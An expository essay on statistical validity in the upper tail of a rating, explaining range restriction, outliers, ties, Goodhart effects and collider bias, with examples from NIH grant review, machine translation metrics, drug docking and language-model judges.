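# Testing whether a rating can pick the best candidates: validity in the upper tail

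## The problem: a rating is judged on everyone but used on the best

Organisations with more candidates than money usually choose among them by a rating, which is a score available at the time of the choice. The rating might be a panel's mark for a grant proposal, a reviewer's score for a conference paper, a computer model's estimate of how well a molecule will work as a drug, or one AI system's grade for another's answer. The organisation cares about the candidate's later value, such as what the research found or whether the drug helped patients. Some writers call the rating the proxy and the later value the target. The pool is the set of candidates considered in one choice.

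People select on a rating because later value takes too long or costs too much to measure. A panel can score a proposal in a few hours, while the research takes years. A chemist can score far more molecules on a computer than any laboratory could afford to make and test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, produces its ratings in two rounds. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the process. At least three reviewers first read each proposal and score its likely impact from 1 to 9. The better-scoring half generally goes on to the full panel for discussion. Every member then scores the proposal, and the average of those scores is its final rating.

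Later value has to be measured independently of the rating. If the same opinions go into both, agreement between them proves little. Past funding decisions have the same defect when used to measure later value. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public funder, plans a trial that compares what an AI system would have concluded about old applications with the decisions made at the time. Such a trial can measure how closely the AI reproduces the old decisions, but not whether the AI or the original assessors found the best research.

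The selection fraction is the share of the pool that an organisation picks, and in research funding it is often small. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the success rate for research project grants as 21.3% in 2023, 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, when there were 62,592 applications and 8,161 awards. Some European schemes have lower rates. The European Research Council's 2027 starting grants, for early-career scientists, drew 7,710 applicants for 373 awards, a projected success rate of 4.8% according to Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026). The European Innovation Council's *EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (2026) reports 30 winners among 647 eligible proposals, or 4.6%.

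The rating's influence on which proposals get funded varies. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* lists "paylines", cut-offs in the ranking of proposals, at the 10th and 17th percentile for its standard grants in 2024. That year the institute made 888 new awards within its paylines and another 336 as exceptions. NIH as a whole has since moved away from paylines. In August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing final scores even to its own programme staff, who would see only whether a proposal fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the lower half. One of its reasons was that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". But at a success rate of 13%, the top quarter holds nearly twice as many proposals as NIH can fund, so someone still has to choose among the best-rated, whether or not they can see the scores.

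### A worked example

A funder receives 1,000 proposals. Panels rate them all, and the funder has money for 50, a selection fraction of 5%. Later value becomes known after two years. Across all 1,000 proposals, the correlation between rating and later value is 0.5. (How anyone could learn this is a real difficulty, since many applicants who get no money never carry out the project. For the moment, take the 0.5 as given.)

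The standard deviation measures how spread out the candidates are. It is roughly the typical distance between a candidate and the average, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. The normal curve is a bell-shaped distribution in which about 68% of candidates lie within one standard deviation of the average, about 95% lie within two, and 5% lie more than 1.64 above it. In the example, both the ratings and the later values roughly follow this curve, so the cut-off for funding is 1.64 standard deviations above the average rating.

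Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is the average, over all candidates, of the rating multiplied by the later value, with each expressed in standard deviations above or below its average. It lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. When both quantities are normally distributed and the relation is the same across the whole range, multiplying a candidate's rating by r predicts its later value, again in standard deviations from average. At r = 0.5, a candidate rated two standard deviations above average has an expected later value one standard deviation above average, though actual values vary widely around that prediction.

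A correlation of 0.5 may not justify funding the 50 top-rated proposals, though many people would say it does. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that teams who use one language model to judge the output of others often treat an r of about 0.5 as a sign that they can safely select on the judge's scores. The paper tested such a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the top-scored answer to each prompt gained only 21.0% as much over a random pick as a perfect choice would have.

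The 95% confidence interval around that 21.0% ran from 18.9% to 23.3%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. This interval is narrow, so chance does not explain the poor result. Most of the shortfall arose because Landesberg's correlation mixed thousands of prompts, and the four answers to each prompt tended to be good or bad together. A funder with a single pool of proposals does not have this problem, so the 21% figure does not carry over to grants. Funders can still fall into the habit of reading a correlation of 0.5 as a pass mark, however, and a plot of the funder's own proposals gives a separate reason to distrust that habit.

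At a correlation of 0.5, a plot of the 1,000 proposals with rating on the horizontal axis and later value on the vertical axis is a broad oval cloud that leans up to the right. The 50 funded proposals lie to the right of a vertical line at the cut-off, 1.64 standard deviations above the average rating. About 740 proposals have ratings more than a full standard deviation below the line, and only about 110 lie within half a standard deviation of it on either side. A correlation is an average of products, so points far from the average weigh more, but the 50 funded proposals still supply only about 22% of the 0.5. The rest comes from proposals that the funder turned down, many of which were never close to being funded.

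The overall correlation depends little on what happens to the right of the line. Suppose the 50 funded proposals keep their high average later value, but their ratings don't predict which of them will do better. The overall correlation falls only from 0.500 to 0.497. With 1,000 proposals, nobody would notice that drop, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. Even if the 50 turn out on average no better than the whole pool, while the relation below the line stays the same, the overall correlation is still about 0.40. A funder who saw only that number would think the rating somewhat weaker than hoped, although it would be no better than a lottery for choosing the 50 proposals.

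### Three questions behind one number

Asking whether a rating "works" can mean asking at least three different questions. In the example, their answers differ widely even if the relation between rating and outcome is equally strong at every rating level.

Choosing by the rating clearly beats choosing at random here. The 50 top-rated proposals have ratings averaging about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. At r = 0.5, their later value averages half that, or about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while 50 proposals chosen at random would on average be at the mean. This may be all that matters to a funder with 50 equal grants to give.

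A funder needs to know whether the rating puts the top candidates in the right order if it gives larger sums to higher-ranked proposals, or if a budget cut moves the funding cutoff from the 50th proposal to the 30th. The expected later values of the proposals ranked tenth and fortieth differ by about 0.29 standard deviations, but the later values of proposals with identical ratings have a standard deviation of 0.87 in the same units. The tenth-ranked proposal therefore turns out better than the fortieth only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the order were random.

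In the example, the top-rated proposal has roughly a 4% chance of being the best of the 1,000, which is about forty times better than picking at random but still low. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a collection of simulations and formulas about extreme values, finds that for the top scorer on one normally distributed measure to have an even chance of also being the top scorer on another, the correlation between them must be about 0.78 with 10 candidates and about 0.91 with 100. For any correlation below 1, the chance shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

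### Why the top-rated candidate is seldom the best

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) helps explain this last result, which surprises people more than the others. Basketball players are very tall, but the best are not the tallest, and the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best of their time. Lewis thinks extremes often have drawbacks, such as a loss of agility in very tall players, but doubts that these explain a pattern that turns up nearly everywhere, and points instead to the shape of the plot.

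On a scatter plot with rating on the horizontal axis and later value on the vertical, correlated points form a rough ellipse, which is slimmer when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has no corner at the upper right, so its topmost point, where later value is highest, is above and to the left of its rightmost point, where the rating is highest. With enough candidates to fill in the curved edge between those points, the candidate with the highest rating usually won't be the one with the highest later value.

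Lewis also gives a causal explanation, using a simplified example in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal measure, and the two traits are unrelated. For every 10 people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there might be 500 who are three above. The 10 are probably unremarkable in conscientiousness, because so small a group is unlikely to include anyone exceptional in an unrelated trait. About 11 of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which would make them richer than a typical member of the group of 10. The 10 are still richer on average, but the single richest person probably comes from the 500 because that group is so much larger.

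A commenter on Lewis's essay illustrated the effect of group size by comparing the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans with the ten best among the next 100,000. The commenter estimated that the two teams would be about equally good, because the second group's hundredfold advantage in numbers would offset the first group's height advantage of roughly four inches. Similarly, in the grant example, each proposal ranked 2nd to 50th is a slightly worse bet than the one ranked first, but there are 49 of them.

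The ellipse depends on the quantities being roughly normal. When another commenter simulated a predictor with a few enormous values, its highest value identified the highest outcome very well, because those few values outweighed everything else that affected the outcome. The ellipse is a good description when ratings and later values are closer to normal. A rating can still be useful if the top-rated candidate is not the best, since this happens at any correlation below 1 once the pool is large enough. Lewis points out that some other candidate is probably better than the one with the highest estimate, but nobody knows which, so the candidate with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

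The conclusion that the rating beats a random choice assumes that ratings are as strongly related to outcomes among the best-rated proposals as they are lower down, which the overall correlation cannot show. To test this, the tester first has to work out how much the correlation should weaken in the upper tail, meaning among candidates rated high enough to win or nearly win, because some weakening there is normal. The test then has to copy the real decision, with the same kind of pool and the same selection fraction, and use a statistic that measures success at that decision. The next step is to collect outcomes, which are scarce among so few candidates, and interpret the result, since a weak figure can have several causes besides a bad rating. Only then can the funder decide how much of the allocation to leave to the rating, and it will need new evidence if selection gets stricter or applicants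 learn what earns a high score.

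## Why the overall correlation can overstate usefulness at the top

The correlation between rating and later value is usually lower among the best-rated candidates than among all candidates. Part of the drop is arithmetic and occurs even when the rating is sound. The rest can come from a few hopeless candidates who raised the overall correlation, or from faults in the rating that appear only at high scores. A funder needs to distinguish these causes because only the last two can harm its choice of proposals.

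### Range narrowing

In the grant example, ratings across the 1,000 proposals run from about three standard deviations below average to three above. Almost all of the 50 funded proposals have ratings between 1.64 and 3. Proposals that close together in rating differ in later value mainly for reasons the rating does not capture, so the correlation between rating and later value is weaker among them. Psychologists call this range restriction. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) gives the example of age and athletic performance. Age explains little of the difference in performance among college students, even though toddlers and eighty-year-olds both run more slowly than a typical student.

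A short calculation gives the size of the drop. Let ρ (rho) be the overall correlation, 0.5 in the example, and let u be the standard deviation of the ratings in the tail divided by their standard deviation in the whole pool. With both quantities measured in pool standard deviations from average, a candidate's later value is ρ times its rating plus a remainder that the rating cannot predict. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, adds up across unrelated parts. Later value has a variance of 1 in the pool and the predictable part accounts for ρ² of it, which leaves 1 − ρ² for the remainder. In the tail, the variance of the predictable part shrinks to ρ²u², while the remainder keeps its 1 − ρ². A correlation equals the slope of the line, here ρ, times the rating's standard deviation divided by that of later value. In the tail, therefore:

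tail correlation = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the top 5% of a normal curve, u² is about 0.138 and u about 0.37. With ρ at 0.5, the numerator is 0.186 and the denominator 0.886, so the tail correlation is 0.21. The correlation falls because selection shrinks the spread of the ratings by almost two thirds but the spread of later value by only 11%. The rating is still as good as before, since one more standard deviation of rating still adds half a standard deviation of expected later value. A funder that finds a correlation of 0.21 among its grants has therefore found what a rating with an overall correlation of 0.5 would produce. Even a rating with an overall correlation of 0.9 has a tail correlation of only 0.61 in the top 5%.

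Psychologists usually run the calculation the other way. They have outcomes only for the people an employer hired or a university admitted, and they want the correlation among all applicants. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives Thorndike's formula, the standard one for this. Swapping the roles of pool and tail turns it into the formula above. Both versions assume that the slope is the same in the tail as elsewhere, and that outcomes scatter equally widely around the prediction at every rating. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) describes these assumptions. Normality matters only for the value of u, which a funder can compute directly from its own ratings before any outcomes arrive.

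The formula also assumes that the funder chose by the rating alone. When other criteria also count, the correlation among the winners can change sign. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school, with test scores and school grades that were unrelated to each other, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, the correlation between test scores and grades was −0.71, because anyone weak on one had to be strong on the other to get in. The test's correlation with success in the course fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. Grades had a weak positive correlation of 0.20 with success among all applicants, and the same arithmetic gives a correlation of about −0.17 among those admitted.

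This point was central to a dispute over the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools. A study of astronomers who had won competitive fellowships found that their physics GRE scores varied widely, and concluded that there was no evidence that the test predicts success. Small responded by simulating admissions in which scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance across all applicants and programmes admitted 23% of them. Even then, some successful students would be expected to have low scores, because they were admitted for other strengths. Small also found that a narrowed range of scores and badly weighted admission criteria can each make the observed correlation misleadingly low or even negative.

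Compensation of this kind may explain a reversal in *BenchScope* (2026), which compared AI models on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). The rank correlation between the two was about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.635 within a subset weighted towards well-known models. If a model can become well known by excelling at either skill, well-known models will tend to be strong in one and weaker in the other. This explanation is a guess, but the reversal shows that an overall correlation of 0.5 does not guarantee even a positive correlation within a selected group.

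### Easy contrasts

A correlation also rises when the pool contains a few candidates so bad that any rating would catch them. Suppose the correlation is only 0.34 among 980 of the 1,000 proposals. The other 20 are hopeless, perhaps half-finished or on the wrong subject, and lie four standard deviations below the rest on both rating and later value. The correlation across all 1,000 is then 0.50, but spotting those 20 barely helps the funder choose 50 from the others. The funded proposals would average about 0.7 standard deviations above the pool in later value, compared with 1.03 if the correlation of 0.50 held throughout the pool.

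For example, developers compare machine translation systems using automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a translation without a human reader. The best known, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for metrics, and for some years it ranked them by how well their scores correlated with human ratings across the competing systems. In 2019 the organisers reported correlations as high as 0.9 for the leading metrics, but when they kept only the four best systems, the correlations often fell sharply and some turned negative.

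In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the same data and doubted that they showed metrics failing on good translations. Four systems are too few for a stable correlation. From German to English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human scores among the top four systems, but it ranked the second- to fifth-best systems in the same order as humans did. When the researchers moved a fixed-size window from the worst systems to the best, the correlation fluctuated with no consistent trend. They concluded that, with typically 10 to 15 systems per language pair, the data could not show whether metrics get worse as translations get better.

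They found a clearer problem at the bottom of the range. They flagged systems whose human scores were very far from the median as outliers and recomputed the correlations without them.

| Translation | Metric | Systems, all / without outliers | Correlation, all | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 22 / 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 22 / 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
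| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 11 / 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Finnish | BLEU | 12 / 11 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 11 / 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the original text, is the extreme case. Nearly all of its 0.92 correlation came from correctly giving a low score to one terrible English–German system. Among the remaining systems, its scores were unrelated to human judgement. The Gujarati row shows why outliers shouldn't be deleted routinely. Most metrics scored a bad system too high there, so removing that system hides a real mistake and raises the correlation.

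In 2021 WMT switched to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as human raters do. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) attributes the switch partly to the influence of outliers on the correlation. By 2024 the official measure was soft pairwise accuracy, a refinement that, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair with a graded one based on statistical significance. The 2019 figures describe metrics of that time and shouldn't count against current ones. But any pool with a long tail of weak entries can inflate a correlation in this way, and so can a pool that mixes easy and hard contexts, as Landesberg found with prompts.

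### Faults confined to the top

A rating can predict well over most of its range and still fail at the top, where the funder uses it. This failure barely changes the overall correlation. In the earlier case, where the rating predicted nothing within the top 50, the correlation fell by only 0.003.

Ceilings and ties are the simplest case. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had four language models grade attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two used a broad part of the scale, while the other two's scores clustered near 10, which makes the candidates hard to tell apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared model-given scores with known preferences between pairs of answers. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised that to 92.6%, so more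 than 40% of pairs were tied. In Landesberg's data, the judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons.

Suppose the marking scale in the grant example has a top mark, and 120 proposals that would otherwise have had different ratings all receive it. The overall correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.49, but the funder now has 120 equally rated proposals for 50 grants. If it draws lots among them, the average later value of the winners drops from 1.03 standard deviations above the mean to 0.83.

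The relation may also flatten, so that above some point a higher rating no longer means a better candidate. Or it may turn down because whatever earns an extreme score also has a drawback, as when very tall basketball players are less agile. Not every relation flattens, though. In drug discovery, docking programs estimate how well a molecule would fit a target protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a search through 2.6 billion molecules with one through 7 million. The share of tested molecules that worked kept rising as docking scores improved, and among high-scoring molecules that share was higher for the larger search. The researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, so the comparison between searches is rough.

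Outcomes sometimes scatter more widely at high ratings. For example, panels may give their highest marks to ambitious proposals, which either do very well or fail. If the scatter around the prediction doubles among the 50 funded proposals, the tail correlation falls from 0.21 to about 0.11. The average later value of those proposals stays at 1.03, because the wider scatter is still centred on the same prediction. So a tail correlation below the value in the formula doesn't prove that the selection was worse. Outcome data from the tail are needed to distinguish wider scatter from a flat relation between ratings and outcomes.

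Large errors in the rating itself do more harm. They are much more common when errors are heavy-tailed than when they follow the normal curve. Suppose the panels badly misjudge ten proposals of average worth and rate each three standard deviations above the mean. The overall correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, but those ten receive a fifth of the grants, and the average later value of the 50 funded proposals falls to about 0.86.

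How bad this becomes under stricter selection depends on how the errors are distributed. Several papers discuss this question under the name of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. They treat the measure as true value plus an error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and true value fades only very slowly as the measure is pushed towards its maximum, but it can turn negative when the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the average true value of those above the cut-off grows without bound as the cut-off rises, provided that the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently thin tails, and that true value has no upper limit.

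Whether a rating's errors are independent of candidates' true value matters as much as tail shape. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the least valuable candidates tend to have the largest errors, so the candidate with the highest rating has the lowest value. The case is artificial, but it shows that selecting more strictly on a rating that is positively correlated with value does not always help.

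### What the overall correlation does tell

For all this, the overall correlation answers one question well as long as the relation is straight all the way up. The question is how much better than average the chosen candidates will be. The prediction for each candidate is ρ times its rating, so the prediction for the chosen group is ρ times their mean rating:

selection gain = ρ × mean standardised rating of those chosen

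For the 50 funded proposals, this gain is the 1.03 worked out earlier. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give the general formula for normal quantities. In it, the mean rating of the selected candidates depends only on the fraction selected, and equals the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by that fraction, here 0.103 / 0.05, or about 2.06. The gain formula does not require equal scatter, whereas the tail correlation formula does.

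The two formulas move in opposite directions as selection gets stricter. With an overall correlation of 0.5 and normal quantities:

| Selection fraction | Tail correlation | Mean rating of those chosen | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

A funder that picked only ten of its 1,000 proposals would see the weakest correlation among its grants but get the largest gain per grant. Anyone who judged the rating by its correlation in the tail would therefore score it lowest where it adds the most per grant. Zimmermann and colleagues recall that the British psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination as a means of selection by how well it predicts the order of merit among those it selected.

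Lu and Smits also prove, without assuming a normal distribution, that when the number of places is fixed, shrinking every error in the assessments by the same proportion never lowers the average value of those selected. This guarantee doesn't hold for a fixed pass mark, because the number who pass also changes. If the mark is lenient enough that most candidates clear it, more noise can raise the average of those who pass, even though the selector makes more serious mistakes. A funder with 50 grants to give has a fixed number of places, so a less noisy version of the same rating is never worse for it.

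The correlation also fixes how often the rating puts two randomly drawn candidates in the right order. Under normality,

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The reason is that the differences between two candidates, in rating and in later value, are themselves normal and have the same correlation ρ, and a nineteenth-century formula gives the chance that two such quantities share a sign. A correlation of 0.5 means 67% accuracy. Among the 50 funded proposals, whose ratings are closer together, accuracy falls to about 56%.

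Lee, Yang and colleagues (*Predict the Reward, Not the World*, 2026) used both relations to test whether a weak judge can match a stronger one by rating more candidates. They trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning programs would score better when run, and it was right on 79.4% of 12,438 test pairs. A general-purpose language model was right on 61.5% of an overlapping set. The arcsine formula converts these accuracies into correlations of 0.80 and 0.35. Picking the top-rated candidate gives a gain of the correlation, ρ, times the expected highest rating, which is 1.42 standard deviations for eight candidates. The better judge gains 0.80 × 1.42, or about 1.14 standard deviations. To match that, the weaker judge needs an expected highest rating of 3.21, which takes 907 candidates.

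The expected maximum grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the pool size, so adding candidates is a poor substitute for improving accuracy. Lee and colleagues present the figure as an idealisation. Real scores have limits, and whether 907 candidates are worth having also depends on what they cost. For a funder, the comparison suggests that a modest improvement in the rating could be worth more than attracting many more applicants of the same quality.

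### Why joint extremes fade, and when they persist

With two candidates, the chance that the top-rated one is also the best equals the pairwise accuracy, which is 67% at a correlation of 0.5. For the pool of 1,000 proposals, the chance is roughly 4%. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the chance at a correlation of 0.25 was 58% with two candidates and 11% with 20. Random picking would give 50% and 5%, so the rating did about 1.2 times as well as chance with two candidates and about 2.2 times as well with 20.

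The chance falls because a larger pool holds more rivals, as in Lewis's example of the two groups, and because the closest rivals have ratings nearer to the leader's. Among ten normally distributed ratings, the highest exceeds the second by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Among 1,000, the gap is only about 0.3. At a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.3 gives the leader an expected lead of 0.15 standard deviations in later value, while each candidate's later value varies around its prediction by a standard deviation of 0.87.

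How far this holds for quantities that aren't normally distributed depends on tail dependence. This is based on the share of candidates in the top few per cent by rating that are also in the same top percentage by later value. Tail dependence is the limit of that share as the percentage approaches zero. For normal quantities with a correlation of 0.5, the share is 24% for the top 5%, 13% for the top 1% and about 5% for the top 0.1%. The limit is zero for any normal pair whose correlation is below 1.

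Other distributions with the same correlation behave differently. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a normal curve with much heavier tails. A pair of such quantities with a correlation of 0.5 has a tail dependence of about 31%, so nearly a third of the most extreme candidates by rating are equally extreme by later value, however high the cutoff. A single random factor scales both quantities, so a candidate who is extreme on one is often extreme on the other. With an overall correlation of 0.5, heavy tails can therefore help the selector if the rating and later value share them, or do harm if only the rating's errors have them.

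## Matching the test to the selection decision

The funder can't tell from the overall correlation which of these situations it is in, so it needs a test that copies its own decision. Before collecting any outcomes, it should write down the pool, the selection fraction, the alternative to the rating, the later value and when to measure it, and the unit within which it makes each choice. If it decides these afterwards, it can end up with whichever version makes the rating look best.

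The pool should contain only the candidates that the rating is used to choose among. At NIH, for instance, generally only the better-scoring half of proposals reaches the full panel, so the panel's average only has to separate proposals within that half. If the funder in the grant example worked this way, the pool for testing its panel scores would be 500 proposals and the selection fraction 10%. Putting the other 500 back would raise the correlation by adding comparisons that the panel never has to make. Setting the selection fraction too high causes a similar problem. If the test looked at the 200 top-rated proposals, it would include 150 that the funder can't afford, and good results across the 200 could hide a fault confined to the top 50.

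The benefit of selecting by ratings can depend on whether the alternative is a lottery or the funder's present method. Ratings with a correlation of 0.5 bring a selection gain of 1.03 standard deviations over a lottery. If the present method has a correlation of 0.4, it already gains 0.82, so switching adds only about 0.21. That difference comes entirely from proposals that just one method would fund, so only their outcomes help to measure it.

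The definition of later value and the date for measuring it need to be fixed because different measures favour different proposals. A funder that looks at papers after two years, citations after five and patents after ten, then reports whichever measure agrees best with the ratings, will overstate how well the ratings work. The people who measure later value also shouldn't see the ratings.

### Testing inside the unit of choice

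The unit is the set of candidates that compete directly with one another. It may be a whole funding round, one field within it, or the answers to a single question. Landesberg's study of AI judges shows how misleading a test can be when it doesn't account for these sets.

The 5,000 prompts in the study came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different AI models. Each prompt had four serious candidate answers. Three came from one Llama model, two of them under identical instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The decision was to pick the best of the four answers to a given prompt, which never requires choosing between answers to different prompts.

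An answer's score can be split into the average for its prompt and the answer's own distance above or below that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Only the remaining 26% and 19% came from differences among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation combines the two levels:

overall r = r between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19)

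The second square root is about 0.22 and the correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the second term is only about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from the judge and the reference scores agreeing about which prompts had good answers in general. That agreement doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt.

The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. It achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random pick, which is the recovery figure reported earlier. This was partly because of ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, which is why 67% of pairs were tied, and in 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the user gets a random one, worth 0.74 on average,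 even if the judge is right that this prompt drew better answers than most.

Five other judges, now older models, scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall r | r within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

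The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped second and third place. Five judges are too few to prove much, but a developer choosing among judges on one fixed set of prompts might safely use the overall correlation. It doesn't measure how good the chosen judge's selections will be, however. Landesberg also accepts overall agreement as a suitable measure for comparing whole models across many prompts, since prompt averages are then part of what the developer wants to know.

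The candidate pool matters as much as the unit. Each prompt also had a fifth answer, which a model had written badly on purpose. Including these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious ones. Recovery also rose, from 21.0% to 67.2%. So even a statistic built around the selection decision can be inflated by candidates that no one would seriously consider.

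The overall correlation can rise without changing which candidates are chosen. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores, replacing each score with the reference score that usually went with it, while keeping the order the same. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery, because selection depends only on the order.

In a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong, 70% of the variance lay within problems. The overall correlation, 0.38, was therefore much closer to the within-problem correlation, 0.30. A well-matched test avoids false reassurance, but the rating can still be weak, and here recovery was only 30%.

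One remedy for ties is to show the judge two answers at once and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But when the judge made a choice on pairs that it had previously tied and the reference scores had not, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time.

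Choosing one answer from four is a different decision, and there the evidence conflicts. An analysis that combined incomplete sets of comparisons put recovery at 51.3%, against 20.7% for scores. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs in each set of four, comparisons recovered less than scores did. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used at least twice as much text, and so cost more. These tests covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. With scores, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts, so the small tests are a weak guide to results elsewhere. They do show that a developer who needs the best of four answers shouldn't rely on a test of choosing between two.

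The main result is limited because it comes from one judge using one scoring scale, and the reference scores are themselves proxies for answer quality. The candidates also came from more than one model or set of instructions, whereas developers often draw several answers from a single model and keep the best. Landesberg tried that arrangement on 24 prompts and found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%, though 24 prompts are too few to estimate either number precisely. The split between the two levels doesn't depend on these limits, since it is arithmetic and applies to any pool made up of separate contests.

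For example, suppose the grant funder divides its 1,000 proposals into five fields and gives each field ten grants. Suppose also that a quarter of the variance in both ratings and later values lies between fields, and that the field averages of the two are perfectly correlated. Differences between fields then account for 0.25 of the overall correlation of 0.5, and the correlation inside a field is only 0.33. The selection gain over a lottery within each field is about 0.6 standard deviations instead of 1.03, because the funder has fixed the number of grants per field and can't use the rating differences between fields.

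Differences between units can also make the overall correlation too low. Suppose a quarter of the variance in ratings comes from some panels marking more generously than others, for reasons unrelated to later value. An overall correlation of 0.5 would then mean a correlation of 0.58 within each panel, which is the relevant figure for a funder that gives each panel its own share of the grants. If the funder ranks all the proposals in one list, generous marking affects who wins, so 0.5 is the right figure.

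### Which candidates count as the top

The tester also has to decide which candidates make up "the top". The funder knows the ratings but not the later values when it chooses, so a matching test takes the proposals with the highest ratings and follows all of them, including the failures. It is often easier to start from the successes and look up their panel ratings, or to collect every proposal that was outstanding in some way, but either shortcut can produce a negative relation between ratings and later values that doesn't exist in the pool.

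In the grant example, 12 of the 50 top-rated proposals are also among the 50 with the highest later value:

| | Among the 50 most valuable | Not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 top-rated | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Rated lower | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the top-rated proposals, 24% turn out to be among the most valuable, compared with 4% of the rest, so top-rated proposals are six times as likely to succeed. If a researcher studies only "outstanding proposals", defined as those in the top 50 by rating or later value, 912 proposals drop out and 88 remain. The success rate of the top-rated proposals is still 24%, but the rate for the lower-rated ones is now 100%, because they could only enter the study by succeeding. High ratings therefore seem to predict failure. With exact scores in place of the two categories, the correlation between rating and later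 value is 0.50 in the whole pool, 0.21 among the 50 top-rated proposals, and about −0.39 among these 88.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence, in this case membership of the study. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey gives the example of height and jumping ability, which are unrelated in the general population but negatively related among competitive volleyball players. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same pattern between test scores and school grades in simulated admissions.

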